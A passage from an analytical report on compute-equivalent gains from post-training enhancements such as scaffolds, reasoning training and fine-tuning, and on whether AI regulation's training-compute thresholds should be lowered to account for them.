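The condition in the last step is a conjecture that most experts believe. The theorem also assumes that the model has a fixed number of layers, that its size grows at most polynomially with the input, and that its chain of thought is no longer than a fixed multiple of the logarithm of the input size. A map of 1,000 points has a million entries, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so the limit is a fixed multiple of 20 tokens. Current reasoning models write many thousands of tokens, so the theorem doesn't apply to them or show that C′ is missing for scaffolds built around them. It also doesn't rule out that a sufficiently large model could solve every map up to some fixed size, and a benchmark contains only maps up to some fixed size.

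### Narrow and general gains

Even when C′ exists, two methods with the same gain on one test can improve a model by very different amounts overall. Giving a model a calculator might improve its arithmetic as much as ten times more training compute would, but it helps with little else.

Scaffolds optimised for particular tasks can be just as narrow. Kim and colleagues applied the scaffold they had optimised on LawBench and two other datasets to three new ones. The share of tasks the model solved within 64 attempts was 6 to 11 percentage points lower than with the basic scaffold. One reason was that the optimised scaffold let the model give several answers separated by semicolons, which suited legal cases with several charges but not a banking dataset that accepted only one answer.

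*SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) reports that GPT5.4-nano with an optimised scaffold scored 77.6% on SpreadsheetBench, slightly above the much larger GPT5.5 with a basic scaffold (76.2%). The small model caught up only on spreadsheets, and in preliminary experiments optimising the scaffold changed little on most of the study's six datasets.

Davidson and colleagues consider some enhancements more general, including chain-of-thought prompting, majority voting, and agents' planning and error correction. They say developers can often adapt a narrow technique to another field, for example by training a verifier on instructions for biological experiments.

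### Gains on a capability index

A capability index could measure a gain across many benchmarks at once. Ho and colleagues built one from 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. Few models had been tested on all the same benchmarks, but there was enough overlap to place them on a single scale. They estimated each model's capability, and each benchmark's difficulty and steepness, by finding the values that best reproduced the scores. They used one benchmark, WinoGrande, to set the scale's zero point and the size of its units.

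Within families of models trained by the same recipe, capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the slope and b reflects the quality of the training methods. Ho and colleagues used this relation to estimate how quickly those methods improve, but it could also convert the effect of an enhancement. One would test a model with and without the enhancement on all the benchmarks, find the change in its capability, and calculate

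CEG = exp(change in capability / k)

The average slope for three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168, so an enhancement that raised capability by 0.3 would have a gain of about 6. The slopes of the individual families ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, which would put the gain anywhere from 4.5 to 12. The baseline is therefore still very uncertain, even with many tests.

For a narrow enhancement, averaging has a much larger effect. Suppose an index consists of 20 equally weighted tests, and the model's scores are all on the steep parts of their curves. The gain on the index is then roughly the geometric mean of the gains on the tests:

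| CEG on one test | CEG on each of the other 19 | CEG on the index |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 |

The second row is the calculator, and its low figure fairly reflects how little it adds overall. The last two rows have the same gain on the index, but one gain comes from a slight improvement in every skill and the other from a very large improvement in one.

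The result also depends on which tests go into the index. Ho and colleagues note that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Many of the scores came from other organisations, which often used different scaffolds for different models. Measuring a scaffold's effect would require rerunning the tests, since some of the existing scores already include the effect of one.

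A single index captures much of what the benchmarks measure, explaining an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The exceptions reflect specialisation. Several Claude models did better than predicted at fixing software faults and worse at identifying where photographs were taken, while several Gemini models did better than predicted at the photograph task.

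An index doesn't solve the problem of tasks that bare models can't attempt. The formula converts any score into a capability and then into training compute, so it would produce a figure even for the agent that makes ibuprofen. But it assumes that a bare model of the same capability would get the same score, which is false if the task requires equipment the bare model doesn't have.

The enhancement in the table's last row may matter most for safety. A tool that made a model much better at synthesising dangerous chemicals could leave its scores in law, history and programming unchanged, so the index would hardly change. Assessing that skill therefore requires a direct test, with the best available scaffold. But even a gain of 1,000 on such a test could overstate the danger, because making a weapon takes several skills and the model may lack the others.

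## Whether gains hold at larger scale, combine and grow over time

A compute-equivalent gain is measured for one technique, on one set of models, at one time. Anyone who uses it in a forecast also has to make assumptions about how it changes as models grow, how it combines with other gains, and how fast new techniques will add further gains. Researchers have studied these questions much more closely for pre-training than for post-training.

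### Techniques that depend on model size

Some techniques, such as few-shot prompting, do little for small models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) suggests that RLHF and reasoning training would plausibly have wasted compute on a model the size of GPT-2 but became very important for models like GPT-4 and GPT-5.

One reason, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, is that reinforcement learning can work only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model gets 16 attempts at each training problem and succeeds on 10% of attempts, it will solve 81% of the problems at least once. If it succeeds on one in 10,000 attempts, it will solve only 0.16% of them, and the training will have almost nothing to reinforce.

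Other techniques help larger models less. Eli and Joel cite OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 gained less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 did. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, the choice of scaffold mattered most for the smallest model. Larger models probably already have some of the abilities that these techniques supply. A gain measured on small models can therefore be too low or too high for a large one, depending on the technique.

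### Scale dependence in pre-training

The most detailed evidence on scale comes from a November 2025 study of pre-training by Gundlach and colleagues. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

One study replaced the components of a small modern Transformer one at a time with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and all of them together by less than a factor of 10. The study then trained three kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters: modern Transformers, Transformers without the components introduced after 2017, and LSTMs. Both kinds of Transformer improved with compute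 at almost the same rate, so the newer one's advantage was roughly constant. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they treat as typical of notable models in 2023. They also calculated how much developers gained by switching from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The last column of the table gives each change's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

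| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes whose benefit depends on scale account for 88% of the total. A developer who used the same inventions with only 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained a factor of about 20.

The total is very uncertain. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure of 352 relies on extrapolating over more than five orders of magnitude. An earlier version of the study, which Epoch AI and Forethought both quote, extrapolated to about 10²³ FLOP and gave a total above 20,000.

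Gundlach and colleagues may also have understated how much depends on scale. They assumed that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, give a constant gain of 2. Forethought cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute. Their estimates of its size differ considerably. One is 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other is 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

The 88% is also a share of the progress they reconstructed, which excludes gains from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 with improvements in models from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. Under what they call a naive interpretation of their result, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data.

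Josephson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about scale a few months earlier. Three improvements that work at any scale had a combined gain of about 3.5 on a model with 165 million parameters. Josephson estimates from published results that perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain in pre-training came from methods that need a lot of compute to show their benefit, chiefly the Transformer.

### The choice of reference

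When a gain depends on scale, its growth over time depends on the method chosen as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2x when measured against an ordinary Transformer. The models are the same in both comparisons, and the 63% growth doesn't require any new inventions.

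The same thing can happen with a post-training enhancement. Suppose a prompt has a gain of 2 for a model trained with 10²² FLOP, 4 at 10²⁴ and 8 at 10²⁶. If developers use five times as much training compute each year, the measured gain will grow by about 27% a year, even though the prompt stays the same.

The figures from pre-training don't carry over because they concern loss and compare networks trained from scratch, whereas an enhancement changes a finished model. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning and scaffolds could also depend on scale, but left them out of their study. Forethought expects the benefit of reasoning training to grow strongly with scale, and notes that it plateaus much lower on small models than on large ones. It also says the evidence is inconclusive and nobody has measured how the gain from reasoning training varies with compute.

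Such a measurement would be difficult because reasoning training comes after several other stages, each of which can affect the result. Forethought also thinks the main benefit of reinforcement learning is better performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem, which there is no agreed way to measure.

### When gains multiply

Multiplying the separately measured gains of two techniques is correct only if each gain is the same at every scale and neither technique changes the effect of the other. Under those conditions, if one technique multiplies effective compute by *a* and the other by *b*, a model that uses both will score as well as a plain model trained with *ab* times the compute.

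On a straight-line baseline, multiplying gains amounts to adding percentage points:

10^(Δ₁/b) × 10^(Δ₂/b) = 10^((Δ₁ + Δ₂)/b)

Here *b* is again the slope of the baseline, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the points each technique adds. If a model scores 60% and two techniques each add 25 points, multiplying their gains would imply a score of 110%.

Two techniques also overlap if they correct the same mistakes. Suppose each lets a model solve 20 more problems out of 100, but 15 of those problems are the same. Together they add 25 points. If ten times more compute adds 10 points, each technique alone has a gain of 100. Their combined gain is about 320, far less than the 10,000 you would get by multiplying the two gains.

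Multiplying separate gains can also underestimate the combined gain. For example, a verifier is useless if the model makes only one attempt, and making many attempts helps much less without a verifier.

In a small-scale pre-training test, Gundlach and colleagues found that a modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, whereas multiplying the gains from the separate improvements gave 21.7. They therefore reduced the combined gain from the smaller improvements when they calculated the 3,360 figure.

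AlphaCode is a rare example of several enhancements added one after another to the same model. The six additions together raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.2%, a gain of 5.5 percentage points. Counting only the additions that raised the score would give a gain of 6.7 points.

Even these results don't show what each technique is worth alone. Value conditioning added the most, but it works by attaching labels to solutions, so it may have benefited from the tags and ratings added just before it. Separating these effects completely would require testing all 64 combinations of the six techniques, but DeepMind's results cover only seven.

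### A forecast based on guessed overlaps

In 2024, Eli and Joel (Eli Lifland and Joel Becker, writing with Simeon Campos) tried to estimate the combined gain from all the enhancements available at a given time. Starting from their adjusted gains for an average task, they assigned a "composability" between 0 and 1 to each new technique. If the existing techniques have a total gain of G and a new one has a gain of g and composability c,

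new total = G × g^c

With a composability (c) of 1, the gains multiply fully, and with c = 0 the new technique adds nothing. For example, they estimated a gain of 8 from WebGPT and 2 from RETRO, which also looks up text. They set RETRO's composability at 0.2, so adding it raised the total for tools from 8 to only about 9. Adding Toolformer, with a gain of 7 and a composability of 0.3, raised the total to 16.

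They did this for five categories of technique, then combined the category totals in a similar way. The largest total counts in full, the second largest is raised to the power M, the third to the power M², and so on. They chose M = 0.6 by judgement and also tried other values. The table gives the yearly growth they report for each value of M, and the total gain the formula gives for their October 2023 category totals.

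| M | Total gain by October 2023 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,200 | 4-fold |
| 0.45 | 5,700 | 6-fold |
| 0.6 | 46,000 | 10-fold |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million | 40-fold |
| 1 (full multiplication) | 860 million | not estimated |

The total varies by a factor of about 2,000 as M goes from 0.3 to 0.8, and there was almost no data for choosing M. Eli and Joel had expected the agents LATS and ReAct to overlap heavily. On HotpotQA, however, they estimated a combined gain of about 1,850, slightly more than the product of the separate gains (1,600). They weren't sure they had interpreted those results correctly.

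The total of 46,000 is hard to believe. It would mean that GPT-3 with every technique available in October 2023 could match a plain model trained with 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly 30 times the compute of the largest known training run. Eli and Joel themselves argue that no enhancement could realistically make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would keep GPT-2's gain on that task below 10,000.

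Part of the total comes from an apparent error. The running total for fine-tuning data jumps from 30 to 134 when a technique with a composability of 0 is added, but it should have stayed at 30. Correcting this reduces the overall total to about 19,000.

Combining enhancements can also multiply the inference compute needed. Eli and Joel limit enhancements to 100 times the original model's inference compute, but their list includes a verifier that uses 200 times as much and LATS, which they estimate uses about 160 times as much. Using both in full could take 32,000 times the original model's inference compute.

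They acknowledge these weaknesses and ask readers not to take the tenfold yearly growth too seriously. They also expect diminishing returns as people add more techniques to the same model. For longer forecasts, they recommend extrapolating the test scores themselves.

### The 60-fold estimate

One can also estimate progress over time by tracking how much training compute new models need to reach a fixed level of ability. The highest well-known estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

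Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates from ten benchmarks. For each of several index scores, Scher selected the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. A weighted average of the slopes implied that the compute needed falls about 60-fold a year, halving every two months, while the median slope implied a 16-fold fall. After considering other evidence, Scher expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

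These figures describe matching an ability that an earlier model already had. Developers who are catching up can train on the earlier model's answers, which can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. Developers at the frontier have no such model to train on, so progress there may be slower.

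Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model of the same ability would look like a big advance. Scher repeated the calculation without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that his objection was wrong, though he still thought the change in the average was significant and preferred the median.

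Shah's other criticism, that the method is very sensitive to which models happen to be in the data, is harder to answer. The slopes for individual index scores range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the improvement over a year would be 240-million-fold.

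Shah also suspects that newer models do better on the index partly because developers optimise for its benchmarks. But he agreed that the older estimate of 3-fold a year was too low. For the year to September 2026, he predicted a fall of about 13-fold and Scher predicted 20-fold.

### Lower estimates

Most other estimates are lower. Ho and colleagues, a team that included Shah, used their capability scale and the slope of capability against compute in three Llama families. At a fixed amount of compute, the capability of frontier models rose by 0.297 a year. With the average slope of 0.168, this gives

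exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

so the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6-fold a year. The slope makes a large difference here too. Llama 2's slope alone gives about 4-fold, and Llama 3.1's gives about 20-fold.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (pre-training only) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, using model families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
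| Ho and colleagues, comparing models directly | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Epoch AI's best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | |

Agreement between some of these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are based on much of the same data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) also points out that three estimates of 3- to 4-fold a year measure different things. One of them, for example, is based on the price of using models rather than on training compute.

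Even the 3-fold estimate could be far off, because it assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

### How much comes from post-training

These trends mix improvements in pre-training with improvements made afterwards, and nobody has separated the two reliably. Epoch AI says there is too little public data on post-training compute. The main yearly estimate it knows of for post-training is Anthropic's 3-fold figure, which Anthropic calls informal and doesn't explain.

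Dividing a total by the 3-fold estimate for pre-training gives a rough range for post-training's contribution. It is about 3.3-fold if the total is 10-fold, 2-fold if the total is 6-fold, and 20-fold if the total is 60-fold. But this calculation divides recent trends in benchmark scores by an older trend in loss. If pre-training progress has also sped up since 2023, the calculation overstates post-training's contribution.

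One-off improvements can also look like rapid steady growth. Suppose reasoning training reduces the pre-training compute needed for a given score by a factor of 10, and developers adopt it over eight months. During that period, the compute needed will appear to fall 32-fold per year, even if nothing else changes. The trend will continue at that rate only if developers keep finding improvements of the same size. Several of Scher's trend lines cover only about eight months, so a single such change could greatly affect them.

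### The best score at a fixed amount of pre-training

Zhang and colleagues come closer to isolating post-training, because they hold pre-training compute fixed and look at how high models score after post-training. They divided open models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. For each period and test, they drew a curve of score against pre-training compute, meant to lie above 98% of the models. They then checked how many models from the next period lay below that curve.

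The share stayed within 2 percentage points of 98% on four of the six tests: GPQA, MMLU-Pro and two collections of reasoning tasks, BBH and MuSR. Later models exceeded the old curve more often than expected on the hardest MATH problems and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026, including the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss families. Nearly all the best scores were still below the old curves, again with MATH as the main exception. Mathematics scores improved mostly among models with a lot of pre-training compute, and hardly at all among those with little. That fits the idea that reasoning training works better on larger models, though better pre-training data could have the same effect.

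Even an error within 2 points is large when only 2% of models should be above the curve, because it could mean that twice as many are. The last three periods also lasted only three months each, too short for a slow improvement to show up clearly from one period to the next.

The tests may also miss much of the benefit of reasoning. On the GPQA curve, the best attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP is 42%. But OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b, reasoning at high effort, scores 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the same questions. Epoch AI estimates that this model used about as much training compute as GPT-3, which is less than 10²⁴ FLOP. Zhang and colleagues ran all their tests with one leaderboard's standard procedure, which probably gave models little opportunity to reason at length. Their curves are therefore better evidence about the gains from fine-tuning than about the total gains a determined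 user could get.

Estimated progress was much faster with model size held fixed than with compute held fixed. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated best score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Part of this rise could come from extra pre-training, since developers now train small models on far more text. Training a model of this size on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP, but training it on 15 trillion tokens takes more than 10²⁴.

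### Models whose weights are already public

Eli and Joel made their forecast because they wanted to know how dangerous a model could become after its developer released the weights or someone stole them. Other people can then add new scaffolds, prompts and fine-tuning for as long as copies exist, and the developer can't withdraw the model.

The 60-fold trend would exaggerate this effect. Much of it comes from training new models more efficiently, which doesn't improve an old one. The developer has usually applied some enhancements before the release too, so only the additional gain matters:

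later gain = best combined gain available later / combined gain already applied

If the developer's own enhancements had a combined gain of 20, and the best combination two years later has a gain of 200, the released model has improved by the equivalent of a 10-fold increase in training compute.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the later gain has often been small on tests of knowledge and larger in mathematics, especially for models with a lot of pre-training. Their data include many models that others fine-tuned from open models. On four of the tests, these fine-tuned models seldom exceeded the scores that models with the same pre-training compute had already reached. The results provide little evidence about scaffolds or long reasoning, which could improve a released model further.

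People can also give a released model much more training than the cheap fine-tuning in the 2023 survey, as Cursor did to build Composer 2.5. This requires a large budget, whereas anyone can copy a new scaffold or prompt.

After two years, Eli and Joel's range of 4- to 40-fold a year would make a released model equivalent to one trained with 16 to 1,600 times as much compute. This range is too wide to be of much use in deciding whether to release a particular model. Retesting older open models with the latest enhancements would give a better idea of how much they improve after release, and would require no new pre-training.

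## Whether thresholds can be adjusted by the gain

If prompts, tools and further training can make a model as capable as one trained with ten times the compute, a law based on a training compute threshold will miss some of the models it was meant to cover. Dividing the threshold by the compute-equivalent gain might fix this, but how well that would work depends partly on what already counts toward the threshold.

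### What current thresholds count

The most important threshold in force is in the European Union's AI Act. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU amended the Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act*. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September survey of ways to govern models in use, lists the 10²⁵ threshold as in force.

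The EU's total is cumulative and, according to a recital to the Act, includes compute used for any work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Reasoning training therefore counts, but adding a prompt or scaffold does not. Separately, under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, anyone who modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The fine-tuning in the 2023 survey used at most 10%, so none of it would have reached that level, but Cursor's additional training for Composer 2.5 used more than five times the compute that trained the original model.

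California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also has a revenue threshold. US Executive Order 14110 used 10²⁶ FLOP for its reporting rules until President Trump revoked the order. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards the order's threshold.

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes much lower limits, as part of an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. As Ruiloba Portilla describes them, developers would have to declare training runs above 10²² FLOP and get them approved. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP.

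None of these limits includes the compute used to run a finished model. The EU's code of practice does require developers to take inference compute into account (Ord, 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*), but only for models the rules already cover.

### The argument and its arithmetic

The case for adjustment has four premises:

1. Training compute is a good guide to how well a model can perform dangerous tasks.
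2. Post-training enhancements improve a model as much as k times the training compute would.
3. They improve its performance on dangerous tasks by the same factor.
4. Regulators can find an upper limit for k before the enhancements appear.

If an enhancement has a compute-equivalent gain of k, a model trained with T/k compute and then enhanced would be as dangerous as a plain model trained with T. If T is the right threshold for plain models, the law should therefore use T/k.

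The table shows the result for gains of 5, 10 and 30, along with a rough estimate of how many more models the EU threshold would have covered at the end of 2024.

| k | EU (now 10²⁵) | California (now 10²⁶) | MIRI's ban (now 10²⁴) | Extra models above the EU figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²³ | 25–35 |
| 10 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²³ | 45–70 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² | 90–165 |

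The estimates in the last column are interpolations. Using Epoch AI's database, Pistillo and Villalobos found about 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and hundreds above 10²³, but they give no numbers for the levels in between. The estimates are based on the assumptions that "hundreds" means 200 to 400 and that the number of models rises by the same factor with each tenfold drop in the compute level. The true numbers could be higher, because developers have not published the compute for many models.

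The number of organisations affected would grow more slowly. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate this number at fewer than 20 above 10²⁵ FLOP and fewer than 40 above 10²⁴ FLOP.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took an estimated 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so it is below the current EU threshold but above all three adjusted ones. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, at an estimated 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, is above only the lowest adjusted threshold. GPT-3, from 2020, is just below all three.

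The numbers for 2024 are out of date. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) forecast how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. At the upper end, the threshold would cover far more models than regulators could examine closely, even without any adjustment.

A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. Regulators would have judged performance using common benchmarks. Like the compute-equivalent gain, the draft used compute as a unit of ability, but it didn't require anyone to choose a value of k in advance. The final version of the bill, which the governor vetoed, dropped this wording.

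### How closely compute tracks danger

A compute threshold works as a filter if it catches most of the models that deserve a closer look. Dividing the threshold T by the gain k relies on a much stronger assumption, that an enhanced model trained with T/k is about as dangerous as a plain model trained with T. The threshold can still be useful as a filter if that assumption is false.

The essay by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind makes a good case for the filter. Before training begins, developers decide roughly how much compute to use. Auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the figures are comparable across organisations. The most advanced abilities will also probably keep appearing in the models trained with the most compute.

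The same essay gives reasons to doubt any exact equivalence. When the EU drafted the Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute. Reasoning training can now improve a model far more per FLOP than pre-training, but a simple sum counts both kinds of compute equally. When a small model learns from a larger one, regulators also typically leave the larger model's training out of the sum, although much of the small model's ability comes from the larger model.

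Compute is an even weaker guide to individual abilities. Erben and colleagues note that it helps predict average performance over many tasks but not performance on a particular one, and that how capability relates to systemic risk is poorly understood. Mertens and colleagues report a 41-fold spread in compute efficiency among one developer's models, which is larger than any of the adjustments in the table.

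Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 are below California's compute threshold, so lowering it would cover more of them. But better pre-training methods and data may be part of why these models are so capable for their compute, and a gain measured for post-training enhancements doesn't include improvements in pre-training.

### Gains the threshold already includes

Dividing a threshold by the full gain assumes that those who set it meant it for plain models. Erben and colleagues think the EU probably chose 10²⁵ FLOP to cover models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time. The leading model was GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, by common estimates that Davidson and colleagues cite. OpenAI had already fine-tuned GPT-4 with human feedback, and users were already giving it worked examples and asking it to reason step by step.

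If the threshold already allows for some enhancements, only the additional gain matters:

adjusted threshold = T × (gain assumed when T was set) / (gain available now)

If GPT-4's enhancements had a combined gain of 10, and those available now have a combined gain of 30, the EU threshold should fall by a factor of 3, to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing by 30 would count the older enhancements twice. The range of 5 to 30 is especially unsuitable for adjusting the EU threshold, because it comes from techniques already published when the EU agreed on the Act in December 2023.

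The tenfold estimate for reasoning models is a better candidate for adjusting thresholds, since it compares these models with ones that had already gone through ordinary post-training. But it covers only a few mathematics and science tests.

A gain can also be counted twice because the EU total includes the compute for reasoning training, so a developer that does more of it moves closer to the threshold even if the threshold isn't adjusted. To allow for this, one should first divide the gain by the factor by which reasoning training increases total compute, then divide the threshold by the result. With a gain of 10, the adjusted EU threshold would be 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if reasoning training makes up half of the total, and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it makes up 80%.

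Adjusting the threshold T by the gain as usually defined can also give the wrong result. A regulator needs to know how little training compute an enhanced model can use and still match a plain model trained with compute T. This depends on the compute saved at T, which differs from the usual gain whenever the gain varies with scale.

In the earlier example, plain models score 20 × log₁₀(C) and enhanced models score 30 × log₁₀(C). If the threshold is 1,000 units, a plain model at the threshold scores 60. An enhanced model needs 100 units to match it, so the regulator should divide the threshold by 10. The usual definition gives a gain of 31.6 at 1,000 units. Dividing by 31.6 would lower the threshold to about 32 units, where an enhanced model scores only 45.

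### Gains that every model shares

Suppose one model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and another took 10²⁴, and a new scaffold improves both as much as ten times the training compute would. The first model still has a tenfold lead in effective training compute. Regulators who want to examine the most capable models can therefore leave the threshold where it is, but those who want to cover every model above a fixed level of ability should lower it by a factor of 10.

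Erben and colleagues ask the EU to choose between these aims. They favour the first and would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their preferred threshold therefore depends mainly on how fast developers scale up training and how many models the regulator can assess.

MIRI's proposed ban has the second aim, since a dangerous model doesn't become safe because others are more capable. A gain therefore matters in full even if all models share it. The ban's separate limit on post-training offers only limited protection. If reasoning training took as small a share of compute as it probably did for o1, a developer could pre-train a model with just under 10²⁴ FLOP and train it to reason with less than 10²³, staying within both limits. If the gain were again 10, the model would do as well on mathematics and science tests as one trained with almost 10²⁵ FLOP but without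 reasoning training. Users could then add scaffolds and repeated sampling, which require no training compute.

Lowering the threshold for every model is crude, because only some models receive the gain. With a k of 10, the EU would also cover every model between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, including older ones that nobody has improved. Erben and colleagues warn that regulators might have to add a development date to the rule to exclude such models. But someone could still enhance an old model later if its weights are public, so exempting it would carry a risk.

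### Dangerous tasks and future techniques

The published gains come mostly from tests of mathematics, general knowledge, language and programming. Nobody has published a reliable gain for helping to make a weapon, and gains on other tasks are a poor substitute because the gain varies between tasks. For gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort was worth more than 9 times the training compute in mathematics but only 1.4 times in conversations about health. On tasks that require equipment, the gain is undefined, so a threshold cannot be divided by it.

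Narrow training can also make a small model good at one task. Erben and colleagues cite work on the math benchmark GSM8K, where models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. Fine-tuning on synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. If a dangerous skill were this easy to teach, no practical threshold would be low enough to cover every model that could learn it. However, the small models seem to lack the flexible reasoning of larger ones, and many dangerous projects probably require it.

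Future techniques are just as hard to allow for. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model six weeks later. A gain estimated from the techniques known in July would have left out the most important enhancement so far. Forecasts of how combined gains will grow have produced ranges too wide to justify choosing a single number.

Because the gain also grows with the inference compute each user is willing to use, the regulator would have to assume some maximum budget.

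A ceiling on the total improvement would solve this, and Davidson and colleagues suggest looking for one. They don't propose dividing thresholds by the gain in the meantime. They conclude that rules for large training runs won't cover cheap enhancements, which many more people can develop, and that governments should also regulate enhancements and deployment.

### A separate adjustment for each technique

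Pistillo and Villalobos make the most detailed case for adjusting thresholds. They propose a different rule for each of four techniques instead of a single k. Their main argument is that fairness requires the law to treat models with the same abilities equally, however their developers achieved those abilities. They also argue that the rules would affect few companies. Fine-tuning with 15% of the compute used in a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would cost around $15 million, which only large organisations could afford.

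| Technique | Proposed treatment | Resulting EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it if it exceeds 15% of the original compute | 10²⁵ (the EU already counts fine-tuning) |
| Reusing an earlier model as a teacher | Allow for a tenfold saving | 10²⁴ |
| Expanding a smaller trained model | Allow for a saving of 20–76% | 5 × 10²⁴, or 2 × 10²⁴ to be cautious |
| Extra inference compute | Convert it to training compute and add it | Depends on use |

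The proposal targets models that have gained capability from improvements made after training, so a developer who trains from scratch would face no new limit. However, the numbers in the proposal are less well supported than the principle behind it.

The 15% for fine-tuning comes from a scaling law. Pistillo and Villalobos assume that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, and that a 2% fall is large enough to distinguish from chance. The compute needed for such a fall is

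0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. With the exponent of −0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured, it would take an increase of about 50%. Loss is also a poor measure of what reasoning training adds. This rule would probably have ignored the training that turned GPT-4o into o1, because it used too little compute.

The tenfold saving for reused models is at the high end of the evidence. Pistillo and Villalobos cite the estimate for Orca and a model called MiniMA, whose developers used a fiftieth of its teacher's compute. But in the one direct comparison they plot, the best models trained with a teacher matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. That saving would put the EU threshold for reused models at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁴.

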